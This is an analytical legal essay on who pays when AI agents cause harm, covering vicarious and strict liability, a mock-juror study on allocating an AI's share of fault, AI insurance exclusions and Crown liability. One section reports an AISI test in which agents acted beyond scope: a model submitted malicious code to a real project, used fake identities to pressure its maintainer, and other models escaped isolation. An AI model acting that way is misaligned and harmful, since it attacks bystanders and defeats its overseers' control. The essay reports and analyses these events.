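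Abbott instead uses statistics to decide which standard of liability applies. Under American law, suppliers are likely to be strictly liable when a computer causes an accident, and he thinks this discourages the use of machines that are safer than people. If the supplier proves that its computer is safer on average than a person, he would hold it liable only when the computer behaved negligently. The court would then examine the computer's conduct rather than its design. If later evidence showed that the computer was less safe than people, strict liability would return.

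The chiller agent passes the first part of Abbott's test because it makes a quarter as many mistakes as the managers. The judge would then ask whether a reasonable person would have switched off a full freezer without checking it. If not, the agent was negligent that night despite its good record.

The law already treats employees this way. A manager who has given 39,999 correct commands is still negligent if he carelessly gets the next one wrong, and his employer has to pay. Abbott wants to reduce suppliers' liability, but his way of judging conduct suits advocates who want to increase the liability of English deployers. He briefly considers making a computer's owner liable, as an employer would be, but prefers to hold suppliers responsible because they can best improve safety.

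The choice of test matters even when everyone agrees that the agent is safer. Over 40,000 commands, night managers would make four mistakes and the agent would make one. If all four of the managers' mistakes were careless, the firm would pay £400,000. Under Abbott's way of judging conduct, the firm would pay £100,000 for the agent's mistake, so it would still save £300,000 by switching to the agent. Under Diamantis's standard, in any of the first three markets, the firm would pay nothing and the neighbour would bear the £100,000 loss. The neighbour would then be worse off with the safer agent than with the managers, because the firm would have compensated it in full for their mistakes.

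### Choosing what to compare

A statistical standard also requires the court to decide which activities to compare. Suppose the agent has given 400,000 commands and made ten mistakes, all of them among the 10,000 commands it gave while a freezer was defrosting. Its error rate is one in 40,000 overall but one in 1,000 during defrosting. If night managers make one mistake in 10,000 commands whether or not a freezer is defrosting, the agent makes mistakes a quarter as often as they do overall but ten times as often during defrosting. The agent could pass or fail Diamantis's standard, depending on whether the court takes "the same kind of thing" to mean running chillers or running chillers during a defrost cycle.

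Abbott considers a similar problem with self-driving cars that are generally safer than human drivers but worse at avoiding white cars. He would use the cars' overall safety record to decide whether negligence should replace strict liability, then judge a particular collision by what the computer did. Under this approach, the neighbour in the cold store example could recover damages if a competent manager would have noticed that the freezer was defrosting.

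Ramakrishnan doubts that any suitable comparison exists for systems that can do many different jobs. His example is an AI assistant that runs a whole house, malfunctions and burns it down. No human worker does quite the same job, so there is no human accident rate to use. To compare the assistant with other AI systems, a court would have to decide whether they should have the same underlying model, use the same amount of computing power or do the same tasks. It would also have to decide whether to count software that another company has added to the model.

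These questions are easier to answer for many deployers than for developers. The frozen-food firm gave its agent a job that night managers used to do, so the court can compare the agent with a night manager. The same model's other uses, such as writing poetry and booking flights, do not matter. But the comparison becomes artificial if the agent works in a way no person could, such as adjusting sixty chillers every second. A judge would then have to decide whether the whole night's work was careless, rather than a single command.

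A sensible comparison needs reliable figures, which a single firm may take a long time to collect. At 50 commands a night, the agent would make a mistake about once every 800 nights. The firm would need about 30,000 commands without a mistake, or 600 nights, to be 95% confident that the agent was safer than the managers. The developer of 3,000 copies could collect data on 150,000 commands in one night, so it would hold the best evidence. A court would need to see how the mistakes were distributed as well as the average, because the same average could come from about four mistakes every night across all the copies or from more than 1,300 on one hot night each year.

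The human standard might not last either, because Abbott would compare human defendants with a "reasonable computer" once computers become safer than people. He imagines someone driving at 40 miles an hour who hits a child 150 feet ahead. If a self-driving car would have stopped within 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if no human could have stopped in time. The claimant would first have to show that using the computer was practical, so a driver who could not get or afford a self-driving car would still be judged by the human standard.

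Abbott does not want to base liability on the earlier decision to use a person, because people may still be better at some tasks. If self-driving cars were generally safer but worse on ice, he would not blame someone for crashing on an icy road where the computer would also have crashed. Likewise, a night manager would not be negligent for a mistake during defrosting that the agent would also have made. Otherwise, the manager would have to match the agent's performance, and a firm that kept the manager would pay for some accidents that no human manager could have avoided.

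## Who ends up paying under each rule

If a night manager carelessly spoils a neighbour's stock, the neighbour can sue both the manager and the firm that employs him. If the firm pays, it can in theory recover the money from the manager. An AI agent has no money, so the loss has to fall on the neighbour, the firm, the developer or an insurer.

### The employee's liability

The leading case on recovering damages from an employee arose in January 1949, when a lorry driver for the Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company reversed into his father, who was working as his mate. The father claimed from the company, which was vicariously liable for the son's carelessness, and won £1,600 and costs. The company's insurers paid, then sued the son in the company's name without its consent.

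In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage Co Ltd* (1957), the House of Lords let an employer recover from its driver the damages it owed for his negligence, because an employee has a contractual duty to the employer to work carefully. By three to two, the judges refused to read into the driver's contract a promise that the company would protect him through insurance.

The Trades Union Congress wanted legislation to stop employers recovering damages from their employees. A government committee investigated and found very few examples, according to the Ministry of Labour and National Service's *Lister v. The Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company Limited* (1959). A crane driver in Sunderland had to repay £110 at £1 a month. The managers of a boys' school recovered the full amount from a teacher who had deafened a boy by boxing his ear. In at least one other case, the employer was really seeking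 money from the employee's own insurer.

Many insurers had already made a "gentleman's agreement" in 1953 not to sue employees over injuries to colleagues unless the employer consented. The committee thought the problem was theoretical and recommended no legislation. *Lister* is still good law, according to LawTeacher's *Lister v Romford Ice*, but employers rarely use it.

However, the committee wanted to keep employees liable to victims. An injured person might need to sue the employee if the employer was insolvent, and the committee thought workplaces would be safer if employees remained responsible for their own carelessness.

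An AI agent has nothing to pay damages with, and an award of damages does not deter it. People can respond to the award by retraining the agent or restricting what it can do, but they will do so only if they expect to bear some of the cost.

Losing the employee as a defendant makes little difference when the loss is large. At the Sunderland crane driver's rate, £100,000 would take more than 8,000 years to repay. Losing that defendant matters more when the loss is small and the employer has gone out of business. The man injured outside the pub in *Burger* could in principle have sued the door supervisors.

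The table shows who would bear the neighbour's £100,000 loss if every defendant could pay. In the first three rows, the agent did something that a careful night manager would not have done. The last column assumes a rule that covers business property, although the EU directive does not.

| What went wrong | Deployer treated like an employer | Deployer liable only for its own duties | Deployer strictly liable | Developer strictly liable for defects |
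|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm set up the agent carelessly | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm, perhaps with the developer |
| The developer tested the agent carelessly | Firm, which can seek a contribution from the developer | Developer | Firm, which can seek a contribution from the developer | Developer |
| Nobody was careless | Firm | Neighbour | Firm | Developer |
| Nobody was careless, and a careful manager would have done the same as the agent | Neighbour | Neighbour | Firm | Probably the neighbour |

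### Losses that negligence law does not cover

The table covers damaged property, which negligence law protects well. Ramakrishnan uses the term "remedial black holes" for the gaps that can leave victims of fraud or false imprisonment without a claim, even against a careless developer.

Emotional distress can also go uncompensated, for example when a chatbot has a sexualised conversation with a child. American negligence law allows claims for distress alone only in narrow circumstances, such as seeing a close relative killed. Under the rule on financial loss, a lender who had relied on a careless audit recovered nothing from the accountants in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931).

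Ramakrishnan objects to filling these gaps with vicarious liability because it would leave out companies that don't employ the agent. These include careless testing companies and a cloud provider that kept running a model despite strong evidence that it was causing false imprisonments.

Vicarious liability would also not cover a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download. If a user's copy generates a false claim that someone is an arsonist, the developer is not the model's employer, just as a charity that once trained a young person for work is not that person's employer.

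Ramakrishnan would instead give developers a new duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a human did them. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who defrauded an outsider, although the loss was purely financial. The bank knew, or should have known, that this employee might commit fraud.

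Suppose the frozen-food firm's agent also sells surplus stock. To cover the electricity bill, it sells a wholesaler £20,000 of fish that does not exist. Under employer-type liability, the firm would have to pay the wholesaler. Under Ramakrishnan's new duty, the wholesaler would have to prove that the developer was careless, and would recover nothing if the developer had done all the testing reasonably expected of it.

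The new duty would therefore leave part of the gap open. Employer-type liability would close it, but would not make a careless testing company liable. A legislature could adopt both. The objection about downloaded models is weak when applied to deployers, because they are still using the agent when it causes harm.

### Where jurors put the AI's share of the blame

When several people share the blame for a loss, American juries often assign each a percentage of the fault, which determines how much each pays. A jury cannot assign a percentage to an AI system, because the system cannot be a defendant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with the blame they would otherwise have given the AI system.

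They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each participant read two of four short stories in which somebody lost $100,000:

- A man used AI and other software to make fake recordings of an influencer pleading for help, and a scammer used one of the recordings to trick her husband into paying a ransom.
- A man with kidney disease followed an AI diet plan without seeing a doctor as it advised, added a fast that a friend had suggested, and ended up in hospital.
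- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long passages for other users.
- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to speed up his website, and it deleted a neighbouring shop's records from the server they shared.

In the first phase, participants assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the company that built and ran the AI system, the person who used it, and the system itself. In the second, they learned that the system could not legally be at fault and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how their percentages would affect the payments and could change them.

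Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one story. They did so most often in the stories about the novel and the deleted records, where the system had helped cause the loss. One participant gave it 65% of the blame for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first". Participants who thought AI systems have minds were at most slightly more likely to blame them.

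The participants gave the system some of the blame in 97 of the 389 sets of answers that passed the check. In 71 of those 97, they later moved at least part of that blame to the victim or the user, beyond a small allowance for rounding. They moved it only to the victim in 23 sets, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17.

Some of this is arithmetic, because if a juror removes the AI's share and scales up the other three to make 100%, each of them rises. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found extra blame on the victim or the user in 26 of 95 sets of answers. They left out two sets that put all the blame on the AI, because there was nothing to scale up.

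In the story about the novel, three participants each initially put 10% of the fault on the author, 40% on the AI company, 35% on the editor and 15% on the AI system. They then reallocated the AI system's 15% in different ways. The table assumes that each defendant pays only its own share.

| What the juror did with the AI's 15% | Author bears | Company owes | Editor owes | Author receives if only the company can pay |
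|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | $10,000 | $55,000 | $35,000 | $55,000 |
| Divided it in proportion | $12,000 | $47,000 | $41,000 | $47,000 |
| Moved blame to the author and the editor | $25,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 |

The author would receive $15,000 less under the third juror's answer than under the first juror's if both defendants could pay, and $25,000 less if only the company could. The company would save $25,000. It would owe even less than it did before the juror learned that the AI could not be at fault.

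When the wrongdoer is an employee, American law assigns the employee's whole share of the fault to the employer rather than leaving this to the jury. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury had put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer at 64%. This was above the state's 60% threshold, so the employer could have to pay the other defendants' shares too.

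If courts treated AI systems like employees, they would still have to decide who the employer was. Nguyen and colleagues call the AI company the deployer, but the editor put the system to work for his own purposes. Adding the 15% to his share would make him liable for $50,000 and the company for $40,000. The author would still receive $90,000 if both could pay. Courts may therefore be right to assign the AI's share of the blame to the user, but assigning it to the victim always reduces the compensation.

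In the third phase, some participants learned about rules with a sharp cut-off, such as one that gives victims nothing if they are at least 50% to blame. An on-screen calculator showed the financial result of their answers. These participants crossed the cut-off in only 10 of 258 sets of answers, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not learned about the rules. One juror lowered a victim's share of the blame from 50% to 49%, just enough to allow compensation, but gave essentially the same reasons as before.

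Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could safely let victims recover full damages from any company or user who was careless with generative AI, because few jurors would invent fault to make a rich defendant pay. English courts already let a claimant recover in full from any defendant who is liable for the same damage. This rule protects the victim when one defendant is insolvent, but not when jurors have shifted the AI's share of fault to the victim or when no human was careless.

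These figures are a poor guide to how often real victims would lose money. The participants all had degrees, took surveys regularly and read one-paragraph stories without hearing witnesses or lawyers or deliberating with other jurors. They also all received the same information before the second phase, so some may have changed their answers only because they reconsidered them. In England, judges normally decide negligence claims and have to explain how they divide the blame. Still, the experiment suggests that a law on AI agents should specify who pays for the agent's share of the blame.

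### Care, use and insolvency

Employer-type liability discourages a firm from using an agent that costs other people more than it saves. It also gives the firm a reason to take precautions that no court would know to ask about. If an engineer at the firm suspects that a different setting would make the agent safer, but nobody outside the firm could discover this, a firm that is liable only for provable carelessness has little financial reason to change the setting.

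Both effects depend on the firm being able to pay. In the earlier example, one bad night in a thousand cost the neighbours an average of £100 a night. If the firm has only £40,000 and no insurance, it can lose an average of at most £40 a night, so it will use the agent whenever that saves more than £40, even though the neighbours lose £100. It also won't spend £60 a night on an alarm that would prevent all the losses. Negligence law has the same weakness, because a firm that carelessly leaves out the alarm cannot lose more than it has.

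Making the developer liable instead may help, since AI developers often have more money than the businesses they supply. But when all 3,000 copies failed on one night, each neighbour lost £100,000, for a total of £300 million. If the developer alone were liable and had only £60 million, each neighbour would receive £20,000. If each firm were liable for its own agent, it would owe £100,000, which many of the firms could probably pay.

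Only the developer can correct every copy, so there is still a good case for letting victims claim from both, although suing two defendants usually raises legal costs.

### Insurance for AI agents

A business's ordinary liability insurance would usually cover the night manager's mistake. Until recently, it would often have covered the agent's too, because policies did not mention AI. American lawyers call this "silent AI" cover, and it is now disappearing (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

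In January 2026 Verisk, whose insurance arm drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for physical injury, property damage and certain other harms, including some caused by advertising, if they arise out of generative AI. A narrower version keeps cover for injury and property damage, and another applies to a business's products and completed work. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who has seen a growing number of insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that similar exclusions are appearing in professional liability policies and that many businesses have not checked whether they are covered.

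If an American cold store's insurance has the broadest exclusion, the insurer might pay if the night manager switched off the freezer but refuse if the agent did. The exclusion applies to any trained model that can produce text or code, which describes most agents built on language models, and thawed food is property damage. Lyons expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach.

Cyber insurance may not cover losses caused by an AI agent. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most cyber insurers are clarifying their policies instead of excluding AI. But these policies usually require a security incident, such as a break-in, and an agent can cause a loss using access its deployer deliberately gave it.

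Some companies, including Armilla AI and Munich Re, sell cover specifically for AI failures. Insurers have few past claims to base prices on, and some are considering excluding losses that a single model causes at many businesses at once. The losses at the 3,000 cold stores would be of this kind.

This weakens one traditional argument for vicarious liability, that an employer can easily insure against its employees' mistakes, but it would not give a deployer a defence. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage Co Ltd*, Viscount Simonds said that for nearly 200 years courts had ignored insurance when deciding the rights of two people against each other. If the law made the frozen-food firm liable and its insurance policy excluded AI, the firm would have to pay the £100,000 itself.

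The neighbour would suffer too if the firm could not pay. Under the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010, the victim of an insolvent business can claim directly from its insurer. But the insurer can generally rely on the terms of the policy, including any exclusion for AI. Parliament could require deployers to insure, as it already requires most employers to insure against injuries to their staff. That would work only if insurers sold the cover at a price deployers could afford.

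### Recovering the money from the developer

A deployer that has paid a victim may be able to recover some of the money from the developer, but none from its AI agent. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a defendant can claim a contribution from anyone else who is liable for the same damage, and the judge decides what share is fair. If the developer carelessly skipped its safety tests and the judge held it 60% responsible, the frozen-food firm would recover £60,000 of the £100,000.

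In the defrost case, the developer was careful, so it is not liable to the neighbour in negligence and owes the firm no contribution. Under employer-type liability, the firm would therefore bear the whole loss. By contrast, an employer held liable for a careless night manager could, at least in theory, recover the money from the manager under *Lister*.

The firm could protect itself with a contract requiring the developer to cover such losses. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to settle the matter this way, since both are usually companies that can negotiate. But a small frozen-food business may have to accept a large developer's standard terms. If those terms limited the developer's liability to a year's fees of £12,000, the firm would pay the other £88,000. An English court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in standard terms, but the firm would have to pay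 for a second lawsuit to find out whether this limit was unreasonable.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* restricts these contracts for discrimination claims over important decisions, such as hiring, that an automated system has materially influenced. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each was to blame. The developer is liable under this provision only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, advertised or otherwise provided for.

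The Act also makes it unlawful for either company to use a contract to pass on liability for its own part in the discrimination. There is an exception for a developer that met its obligations under the Act if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not provided for. Both companies can still buy insurance.

Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds the developer 70% at fault and the employer that used its software 30%. Without the Act, a contract clause might have required the employer to cover all the developer's losses, so the employer would have paid everything. Under the Act, that clause is void and the developer has to pay its own $70,000. But if the developer is insolvent, the applicant may receive only $30,000, because the Act does not itself make either company pay the other's share.

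## When the government is the deployer

A government department will not go bankrupt, so a claimant who wins damages against it can expect to be paid. Winning may be harder than it would be against a company, because the claim must fit one of the heads of liability in section 2 of the 1947 Act, and none of them covers the Crown's own negligence in general.

Often this makes no difference. Organisations act through people, so when a department has been careless, one of its officials usually has been too, and the Crown is vicariously liable for that official. It does matter when every official behaved reasonably but the department organised the work badly, or when only the department owed the victim a duty.

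The 1947 Act matters mainly for central government, because many other public bodies are outside it. Local councils are separate from the Crown, and Parliament ended the Crown status of NHS bodies in 1990, so a hospital trust that uses an AI agent is in much the same position as a private hospital.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the 1947 Act would govern a tort claim about its work.

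In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to the *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, the agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

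In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, whose software anyone can use and propose changes to. It also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

AISI and Anthropic published investigations on 23 October. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) reported that the models had caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. AISI had deliberately switched off the usual cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of an isolated environment, unlike OpenAI's models, which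 did so before entering Hugging Face's systems.

Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and a manufacturer had built the software into its chiller controllers. If the controllers then failed and a frozen-food business lost £100,000 of stock, could the business recover the money from the department?

### A claim based on what the AI agent did

The business might first rely on section 2(1)(a), which covers torts by the Crown's "servants or agents". It could argue that "agents" includes AI agents because courts read old statutes in the light of new technology. That principle has limits. In *X v Lord Advocate*, the UK Supreme Court mentioned an earlier case in which it had refused to treat digital editions as "newspapers", although EU law had restricted its choice in that earlier case.

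Even if a court accepted that Mythos 5 is an "agent", the claim would fail because software cannot commit a tort. A claim against a private company would fail for the same reason. The proviso would also defeat a claim against the Crown, because nobody can sue Mythos 5 itself.

### A claim based on a careless official

The business would have a stronger claim based on the carelessness of an AISI official. If the official owed the business a duty of care and breached it by setting up or supervising the test badly, the Crown would be vicariously liable. The proviso would not bar the claim, because the business could have sued the official personally.

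AISI's own report would help the business prove carelessness. It says AISI already used finer controls on internet access in all its other evaluations. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the internet against real people. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not finish the exercise without going outside its scope. AISI also had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, and one might have stopped the agent well before 28 July.

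The department would reply that open internet access and disabled safeguards were common practice in this kind of testing, and that AISI had not expected anything so serious. It could also dispute causation, because some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. A court would consider the common practice but could still find it careless.

This defence would be much weaker after a second incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper also found similar results with other companies' models. An official who has read it can foresee that an agent may attack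 bystanders, whatever the agent appears to believe about them.

The duty of care might be the hardest part of the claim. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise escaped at night and damaged a yacht, allegedly because the officers in charge had gone to bed. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, which would make the Home Office vicariously liable. The case helps the frozen-food business because it shows that officials can be liable for failing to control others who cause damage. But Lord Diplock limited the duty to people with property near the place of detention. Open-source software can end up in machines anywhere, so a court might hesitate to find that AISI's staff owed a duty to everyone who used it.

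The business would also have to find the right official. It would not need to sue that person or necessarily know their name, but under section 35 of the *Crown Proceedings Act 1947*, court rules must require claimants to give the Crown information about the departments and officers concerned. Under section 28, the business could ask the court to order the department to produce its records, but the government can withhold documents whose disclosure would harm the public interest. It can also keep a document's existence secret if a minister thinks revealing it would harm the public interest. AISI published a good deal about its mistakes, but another department might not.

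Suppose the records show that no single official was careless. The person who opened the internet connection had been told that colleagues would monitor the test, and the monitoring team had been told that the connection was restricted. Each reasonably relied on this information, and nobody had the job of checking the whole arrangement. AISI's admission that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved would fit this kind of failure, because it does not attribute the delay to any one person.

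If AISI were a private company, the business could argue that AISI itself was negligent for running a dangerous test without putting anyone in charge of the test's safety. Against the Crown, the business would have to persuade the judge that some senior official personally owed it a duty to organise the test properly. A judge might well find that an official did, so the difference may be small in practice. There is still a difference, because a manager does not owe a duty to every possible victim just by being in charge of a department.

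Section 11 could also obstruct claims about military AI agents, because it preserves the Crown's powers to defend the country and train the armed forces. If a case depends on whether the Crown properly used its prerogative powers (those it has without an Act of Parliament), a minister can certify that an action was necessary for one of these purposes, and the court must accept the certificate. The section seems unlikely to matter for a science department's test of commercial models.

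### Property and statutory duties

A claim under section 2(1)(c) does not require a careless official, because that provision concerns the Crown's own duties as an owner, occupier or controller of property. AISI controlled the computers on which it ran the test, but the common law does not impose a special duty on people just because they control a computer. The business is complaining about how AISI's staff used the equipment, which belongs under section 2(1)(a), just as careless driving does when the Crown owns the van. If section 2(1)(c) covered every careless use of government property, Parliament would hardly have needed the rest of the list.

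The Crown's duties as an occupier would be more useful to a claimant if an AI agent were running a government building. Suppose the agent turns off the lights on a staircase to save electricity, and a visitor falls and breaks her wrist. As the occupier, the Crown has to take reasonable care for her safety, under duties now in the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 that apply to the Crown through section 2 of the 1947 Act. She can argue that the department should have had a safer system without showing that a particular official was careless. An employee who fell on the same stairs could rely on section 2(1)(b), which covers the Crown's duties as an employer. The frozen-food business could not use either route because it was neither a visitor nor an employee.

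Under section 2(2), the business would need a statutory duty that binds both the Crown and other people and lets victims claim damages for a breach. Data protection law is the most promising example, because it applies to departments as well as companies and provides for compensation. AISI reports that the agent researched the project's maintainers. If the agent had unlawfully used or published their personal data, they might have had a claim against the department, but that would not help a business that had lost frozen food.

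### The supplier as a contractor

The business might argue instead that Anthropic was the Crown's agent, since the 1947 Act defines "agent" to include an independent contractor. Anthropic, unlike its model, can be sued, so the proviso would not automatically defeat the claim.

This argument has two weaknesses. AISI ran the test itself, which makes Anthropic look more like the supplier of a tool than a contractor hired to do the work. And even if Anthropic was a contractor, section 40(2)(d) would normally let the Crown escape liability, as the pub operator did in *Burger*.

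The result could be different where a private person would owe a non-delegable duty. Suppose the Ministry of Justice hires a company to arrange prisoners' medical appointments, and the company carelessly sets up an AI agent that cancels urgent ones. If a private prison operator would have to pay an injured prisoner, the Crown probably would too. The Supreme Court thought in *X* that liability for contractors appeared to come within section 2(1)(a), though it did not need to decide the point. But if the company had been careful and only its software had failed, the prisoner would have no tort by a contractor to rely on.

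The frozen-food business could also sue Anthropic directly for negligence, without relying on the 1947 Act. It would have to explain why Anthropic was at fault when AISI had chosen the test conditions. If both Anthropic and the department were liable and the department paid the whole £100,000, section 4 of the Act would allow the department to seek a contribution from Anthropic, as a private defendant could.

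### Challenging an automated decision

Government AI agents may also cause losses by making or carrying out official decisions. Suppose a department's AI agent wrongly suspends a fish exporter's licence, and £100,000 of fish spoils at the port. The exporter can apply for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The judge can cancel the suspension and tell the department to decide again, but that does not compensate the exporter for the spoiled fish.

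A judge in a judicial review case can award damages only if the exporter could have won them in an ordinary claim, and an unlawful decision is not in itself a tort. Even if the exporter proved that an official had set up the agent carelessly, it would also have to show that the official owed it a duty of care, which courts are often reluctant to find when a public body is exercising statutory powers. The tort of misfeasance in public office covers deliberate abuses of power and requires bad faith by an official, so a faulty AI agent would not be enough.

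The 1947 Act separates civil proceedings from judicial review. Its definition of "civil proceedings" excludes cases on the "Crown side" of the King's Bench Division, where judges heard the older forms of judicial review. New Zealand's Crown Proceedings Act similarly excludes applications for review to the extent that they ask a court to cancel, forbid or compel an official act.

The Human Rights Act 1998 may allow a claim even where there is no human wrongdoer, because it makes a public authority responsible for its own breaches of human rights. A victim does not have to prove that a particular official committed a tort. Courts can award damages, but only where other remedies are not enough. If the suspension breached the exporter's property rights, the exporter might recover some damages for the fish. The frozen-food business would find it harder to argue that a fault in its chillers was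 a breach of its rights by the government.

### If courts made private deployers vicariously liable

If the Supreme Court changed its mind and held private businesses vicariously liable for their AI agents, the change would normally extend to the Crown under *X v Lord Advocate*. However, the wording of section 2(1)(a) and the proviso could still prevent this.

A claimant who argued that software is not a "servant or agent" might avoid the proviso, but would also defeat the claim under section 2(1)(a), which is limited to servants and agents as well. The claimant would then need another head of liability.

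A better argument is that if judges were prepared to treat the software's conduct as a tort, they should also treat the victim as able to sue it. The Supreme Court might not want an obscure phrase from 1947 to create a new difference between the Crown and private employers. But the principle that statutes are "always speaking" applies only as far as their words allow. The proviso requires that the victim would have had a claim against the servant or agent "apart from the provisions of this Act", and a victim has no such claim against an AI agent.

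If the Crown won that argument, the old difference between the Post Office van and the grocer's van would return. A neighbour whose food thawed because of a private firm's agent would recover £100,000 from the firm. If the same agent did the same thing in a government food depot, the neighbour would get nothing unless it could prove another claim. The department could choose to pay, but the neighbour would have no right to the money.

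Parliament could prevent this by amending the proviso when it made private deployers liable. It would also have to say that the new law binds the Crown, because a statute generally binds the Crown only if it does so expressly or by clear implication. In *Cooper v Hawkins* (1904), which the Supreme Court mentioned in *X*, a court applied this rule to acquit a War Office employee who had broken a speed limit of three miles an hour.

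A statute that gave deployers their own duty to see that AI agents work carefully would be easier to apply to the government than a clause that treats the AI agent as an employee. Section 2(2) would make the Crown liable for breaking that duty, as long as the statute bound the Crown as well as private deployers and allowed victims to claim damages. The proviso would not matter, because it limits only section 2(1)(a). This is a good reason to prefer the duty. The employee clause could work too, but it would have to override the proviso expressly.

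### New Zealand's debate on direct liability

New Zealand copied the British list of heads and the proviso in its Crown Proceedings Act 1950, and its lawyers have spent longer debating whether to replace them. Susan Couch, who survived a 2001 attack in which a man on parole killed three other people, brought one of the cases that prompted the debate. She alleged that the probation service had supervised him carelessly. In *Couch v Attorney-General (No 2)* (2010), the Supreme Court of New Zealand had to consider whether the Crown could be liable if its servants were not. Parliament later addressed part of this problem by telling courts to disregard certain public servants' immunity.

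The New Zealand Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, went further in its 2015 report, *The Crown in Court*, and recommended that people be able to sue the Crown directly in tort. It was concerned about victims who could not identify the responsible employee or who said the Crown itself had caused the harm. Courts would still decide which duties the Crown owed. Employees would keep their statutory immunities, but the Crown could no longer rely on them. The Commission's press release, *Modernised Rules for Proceedings Against Crown* (2015), announced the report and a draft Bill.

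When the Law Commission first consulted on the idea in 2014, it said the new statute would help courts concentrate on what the Crown had allegedly done wrong and was not meant to widen the Crown's liability. The New Zealand Government did not accept that the change was only procedural. It rejected direct liability in its *Government Response to the Part A of the Law Commission’s report* because it thought the proposal raised serious constitutional and financial issues and might lead courts to extend the Crown's liability.

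The government was right that the change could affect who wins, which makes it more than procedural. A victim of a badly organised AI test could succeed against the department even if no official had personally broken a duty. This is also the best argument for the reform, because the same victim could already succeed against a company.

The government also argued that the Crown serves the whole public and sometimes has to put international obligations ahead of private interests. Those are good reasons for a court to be cautious about claims over policy decisions, but they do little to justify sparing a department liability for failing to monitor its software. The government added that, unlike a company, the Crown cannot be wound up. That may worry taxpayers, because there is no limit to what the Crown might have to pay, but it makes the Crown a more reliable source of compensation.

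The government agreed that the 1950 Act needed modernising but did not think a new Act was justified at the time. The Law Commission's *implementation measures* list still records most of the proposals on Crown proceedings as rejected or under further consideration.

The table shows what direct liability would change for AI agents, assuming that the victim can prove causation and that a company in the same position would owe a duty of care.

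| What went wrong | Private company now | Crown now | Crown with direct liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member of staff carelessly set up the agent | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Each member of staff acted reasonably, but the organisation had no proper system for supervising the agent | Liable | Probably not liable, unless another head applies | Liable |
| The staff and the system were careful, but the agent did something a careful employee would not have done | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

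Direct liability would therefore put the Crown in the same position as a private company, but the law would still treat harm done by an AI agent differently from harm done by an employee. If AISI had organised its test with all reasonable care, the frozen-food business would still have to bear its £100,000 loss.

The wording of a new Act would matter if the law on private deployers later changed. If the Act treated the Crown as a private person for all torts, with no proviso, courts could apply the new rule to government AI agents straight away. If it added direct liability but kept the proviso for vicarious claims, the victim of a government AI agent could still be worse off than the victim of a private one.
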